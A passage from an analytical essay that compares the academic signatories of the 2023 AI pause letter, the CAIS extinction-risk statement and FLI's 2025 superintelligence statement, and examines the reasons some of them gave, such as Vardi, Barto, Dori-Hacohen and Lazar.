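The careers of four other signatories may suggest why they signed, but the *List of Signatories in the Letter* gives no reasons for any signatory. Huw Price, an emeritus professor of philosophy at Cambridge, had directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Daily Nous named him among the philosophers who signed but gave no reasons from him. Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, directed a laboratory on cooperative AI and led technical work at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Michael Osborne was a professor of machine learning at Oxford.

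Stone led a century-long study of AI's implications but said that existential danger did not worry him personally. Similarly, Price's having directed the centre does not establish that he signed because he feared for humanity's future.

### Who explains a signature

The reasons signatories gave imply different conditions for ending a pause, so they could have disagreed about when to let the laboratories start again. Smyth's complaint would justify waiting until researchers had tools for finding out what a trained model can do, however long that took. Stone wanted some experience with each model before the next, which six months might provide. Baldi thought the letter could do some good even without a pause. Miller's argument about consent would require countries outside the United States to have a say.

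Regulation is less prominent in these statements than in the MIT interviews. None of the four academics described the six months mainly as time for governments to write rules, although FLI made regulation a large part of its programme. Smyth came closest with his comparison to cars and drugs.

Stone, Baldi, Smyth and Miller, who all worked at American universities, are only four of the many professors who signed, and they are unlikely to be typical. Stone and the two Irvine professors spoke because a journalist or a university writer asked them, and such writers tend to look for people who have a relevant speciality and are quotable. Miller chose to write, for readers who were used to arguments about existential risk. A professor who signed because a colleague sent the link would have had little reason to publish an explanation.

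The Future of Life Institute also chose which signatories to present to the public. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (September 2023) introduced signatories' reflections on what should happen next. Because the institute was campaigning for regulation, it had little reason to feature people who signed despite disliking its proposals.

All four gave their reasons in English, which limits the evidence further. In the list sample, 22 people worked in continental Europe, Japan or Mexico, and some may have explained their reasons to newspapers or students in their own languages. The Future of Life Institute published the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese as well as English. Comparing only English statements could therefore miss concerns common elsewhere, and it gives American arguments, such as Miller's about his own country's conduct, more weight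 than they had among all signatories.

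## Who went on to sign the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter became public, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its *Statement on AI Risk*, which let academics take a position on extinction alone. The statement is one sentence of 22 words. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

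In its one-sentence statement, CAIS did not specify who should reduce the risk, how or by when, and gave no estimate of how likely extinction was. FLI had proposed a specific measure, with a threshold, a minimum length and a fallback in case the companies refused. CAIS added a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted was more than twice as long as the statement. In it, CAIS explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted experts to see how many others shared that concern. Cambridge researcher David Krueger had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter to draw broader agreement.

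The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom FLI had wanted to restrain, all signed the extinction statement, which did not require them to slow anything down. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 people had signed it on the day of release.

Someone can consistently sign one text and not the other. Peter Stone wanted more time between models but was not personally worried about existential danger, so he had reason to sign only the pause letter. Scott Aaronson had questioned why people who did not fear catastrophe would want a pause. He signed the CAIS statement, and his name is not among the first 500 on the pause letter.

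### Matching the two lists

The fullest available copy of the CAIS list dates from October 2024. It includes 26 of the 68 academics in the list sample, or 38 per cent. For 25 of them, both name and institution match. The other, Roman Yampolskiy, gave no institution on the pause letter, but his name is rare and his profession fits.

This figure is a minimum because the copy ends with a "Show More" button that may hide further names. Someone missing from the copy may still have signed. False names are less of a concern because the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

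An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from 31 May 2023, the day after its release, lists 23 of the 26. The three added later are the Duke physicist Berndt Mueller, Joshua Greene of Harvard and Hector Geffner of Aachen.

Of thirteen academics whom the MIT students quoted by name, six are on the CAIS list: Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola, Steve Petersen, Benjamin Rosman, Alessandro Saffiotti and Moshe Vardi. The other seven are not on the copy of the list used here: Benjamin Kuipers, Alan Winfield, Peter Reiner, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Chuck Anderson, John Edwards and Samuel Tenka.

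The table covers 16 people whose cases are informative. "Not found" means only that the name is missing from the available copies.

| Person | Field | Institution in 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Barto | Reinforcement learning | Massachusetts Amherst | Yes | Yes |
| Phillip Isola | Computer vision | MIT | Yes | Yes |
| Moshe Vardi | Computer science | Rice | Yes | Yes |
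| Pierre Baldi | Computer science | California, Irvine | Yes, by his own account | Yes |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety | Louisville | Yes | Yes |
| David Krueger | AI safety | Cambridge | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew Critch | AI safety | California, Berkeley | Not found | Yes |
| Shiri Dori-Hacohen | Computer science | Connecticut | Not found | Yes |
| Seth Lazar | Philosophy | Australian National University | Yes | Not found |
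| Geoffrey Miller | Evolutionary psychology | New Mexico | Yes, by his own account | Not found |
| Peter Stone | AI and robotics | Texas at Austin | Yes | Not found |
| Benjamin Kuipers | AI | Michigan | Yes | Not found |
| Alan Winfield | Robot ethics | West of England, Bristol | Yes | Not found |
| Peter Reiner | Neuroethics | British Columbia | Yes | Not found |
| Ricardo Baeza-Yates | Computer science | Northeastern | Yes | Not found |
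| Ben Shneiderman | Human-computer interaction | Maryland | Yes | Not found |

The field people gave on the pause letter made little visible difference to whether they also signed the extinction statement. Ten of the 24 people in the sample who gave computing as their field signed both texts, as did 16 of the other 44. But those 44 include many AI researchers who had written only "Professor" on the pause letter. CAIS listed 18 of the 26 people who signed both texts under "AI Scientists" rather than "Other Notable Figures", including eight of the 11 whose pause-letter entries gave no field.

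Huw Price, Olle Häggström, Vincent Conitzer and Michael Osborne had given no reasons for signing the pause letter, though their careers had suggested a concern with humanity's future. All four had signed the CAIS extinction statement by 31 May. They evidently took the risk of extinction seriously by then, but this doesn't establish that it was why they had signed the letter in March.

### Signing without expecting doomsday

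Vardi signed the extinction statement after telling the MIT students that doomsday "is not upon us". His name was probably added late, because the October 2024 copy lists it between two names that are adjacent in the 31 May 2023 copy.

Vardi's two positions are compatible if "a global priority" means one priority among several, since a person can think a danger is remote and still want somebody to work on it. The positions are harder to reconcile if a global priority has to be urgent, because Vardi wanted to deal with present dangers first. He has given no known explanation for his second signature. The brevity of the CAIS statement may have helped, since it was only one sentence long and he had disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter.

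Barto's signature is more surprising because he had complained about untested products, not doomsday. He was on the CAIS list by 31 May, and the CAIS press release promoted him as co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. His worry about objectives that fail to capture what the designer wanted can lead to either concern, depending on how powerful one expects the system to become. His signature suggests that he also took the more extreme outcome seriously, though he said little about it in public.

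These signatures qualify the students' claim that most signatories did not envisage an apocalypse. At least six of the 13 named academics signed the extinction statement, five of them within about six weeks of the interviews. Some may have changed their minds that spring, when the subject was constantly in the news. A simpler explanation is that they did not expect an apocalypse but thought one likely enough to deserve attention. People with that view will tend to name other dangers when asked what worries them most, as Isola and Saffiotti did when the students interviewed them.

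### Extinction without superhuman machines

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut, criticized the pause letter before signing the CAIS statement. FLI had cited a paper she co-authored in 2022. She told Reuters that she agreed with some of the letter's points but objected to how FLI had used her work. She also found it "pretty rich" that Elon Musk had signed a warning about untruth after a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter under his ownership. Her name is not among the first 500 on the pause letter, but it is on the CAIS list from 31 May 2023.

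Her research helps explain this, because she and her co-authors had argued that AI already in use could affect how people make decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", she told Reuters. On this account, AI could contribute to extinction while still under human control, for example by misleading the people who decide whether to launch a missile. FLI had given readers a different impression of her argument by citing her paper in support of a letter about increasingly powerful systems.

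The CAIS statement covers her argument because it does not specify how AI might cause extinction. But she had also complained that important non-existential risks do not receive "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention", and a statement about extinction was unlikely to draw more attention to them. Her reasons for signing are not known, so the connection with her research is an inference.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, whom FLI had also cited, defended the pause letter. He told Reuters it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would have devastating consequences. The same reasoning supports the CAIS statement, and would let someone like Vardi sign it without predicting doom.

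### Seth Lazar's case against the priority

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, is number 368 on the *List of Signatories in the Letter*, and Daily Nous named him first among the philosophers who had signed. On the day CAIS released its statement, he published a rebuttal with Jeremy Howard of the AI education group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI's effects on society.

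In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that recent advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity. They denied that preventing this was a global priority, a term they reserved for problems that are important and urgent. They also thought that "risk from AI" implied an autonomous machine, although a negligent or malicious person using AI could cause the same harm much sooner.

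Lazar and his co-authors then argued that if signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call for the systems to be eliminated. They suspected that most signatories instead thought the danger depended on a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee, in which case harms already under way deserved more weight. They wrote that AI was already hurting people, and that it would increase inequality and help power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies restrict freedom.

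The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first, because a problem's urgency depends on how long preparation takes as well as how soon the harm might arrive. Hendrycks made this point in the press release, noting that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19 and arguing that it was not too early to set up institutions. If a safe design or an international agreement would take 20 years, a danger 20 years away is already urgent. Lazar and his co-authors partly accepted this, since they endorsed precaution and wanted institutions that could deal with new risks as people learned about them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether work on present harms also prepares society for later ones. They believed it did, and asked why anyone would trust society to manage future AI if it would not do the hard work of managing today's.

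They also objected on political grounds, arguing that the company heads who signed were well placed to use the technology to accumulate wealth and power, and that the rules these executives proposed against rogue AI would strengthen their position. This is a reason to distrust the executives' proposals, but less of a reason to reject the extinction statement, which contains no proposal and which many people with no stake in the companies also signed.

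None of this conflicts with Lazar's signing the pause letter. A pause would have constrained the same companies, and FLI had written that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. He may have changed his mind between March and May, but the essay, which doesn't mention the pause letter, doesn't imply that he did.

### Why a name might be missing

Lazar disagreed with the CAIS statement in print, which explains his absence from the list of signatories. Most of the others could be absent because they disagreed, were never asked, or didn't notice that they could sign.

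Absence from the list does not necessarily mean disagreement with the statement. Miller's name is on neither copy, although he had written in March that American companies were exposing the whole world to existential risk, a stronger claim than anything in the CAIS sentence.

Where people worked also suggests that invitations and personal contacts influenced who signed. Five of the seven people in the list sample who worked in Britain signed the extinction statement, as did nine of the 23 in the United States, but none of the seven Australians or four Belgians did. It seems unlikely that Australian professors who had signed the pause letter feared extinction so much less than British ones that belief alone would explain the difference. Others at Australian universities did sign the statement, including the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who had also signed the pause letter. The numbers are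 small, so chance could account for some of the pattern.

Someone at Duke University may well have passed the statement round. Five of 11 consecutive signatories on the October 2024 list work there, but only one of them, the biomedical engineer Marc Sommer, was on the list on 31 May 2023. The four who joined later include Mueller, the physicist from the list sample. CAIS placed him beside his Duke colleagues, far from the main group of physicists.

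Not having heard of the statement is a less plausible explanation, at least for computer scientists. It was international news, and Michael Wellman, who chaired Kuipers's department at Michigan, was among the first to sign. But a professor may read about a statement signed by company heads and Nobel-level scientists without realising that others can add their names, using a form on the October 2024 page.

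The other signatories may also have put some people off. Reiner and Winfield had both criticised the large AI companies. Whatever they thought about extinction, either might have hesitated to join a list with Sam Altman near the top, though neither has said so.

### A third statement, with a policy

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes further than a pause, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the statement as building on earlier open letters, including the center's own from 2023.

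Bengio and Russell signed all three texts. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that both appear on the front page of the 2025 statement, which had 32,214 signatures at the time. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015. It is unclear whether Barto, Vardi or any of the other less prominent academics signed the 2025 statement.

Their signatures on the 2025 statement would be informative because it combines a long-term danger with a definite policy. Signing the CAIS sentence meant agreeing that extinction matters, and signing the pause letter meant supporting, or at least tolerating, a six-month halt. Signing the 2025 statement means supporting a ban with no fixed end.

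A signature would still not show that someone signed because of extinction risk. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to the statement also mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security. The statement's condition of strong public support could also appeal to people who had not signed the CAIS statement. Lazar and colleagues had asked in 2023 whether there was "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all", and Miller's objection had also been about consent. The institute likewise complained in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies were proceeding without broad public consent.
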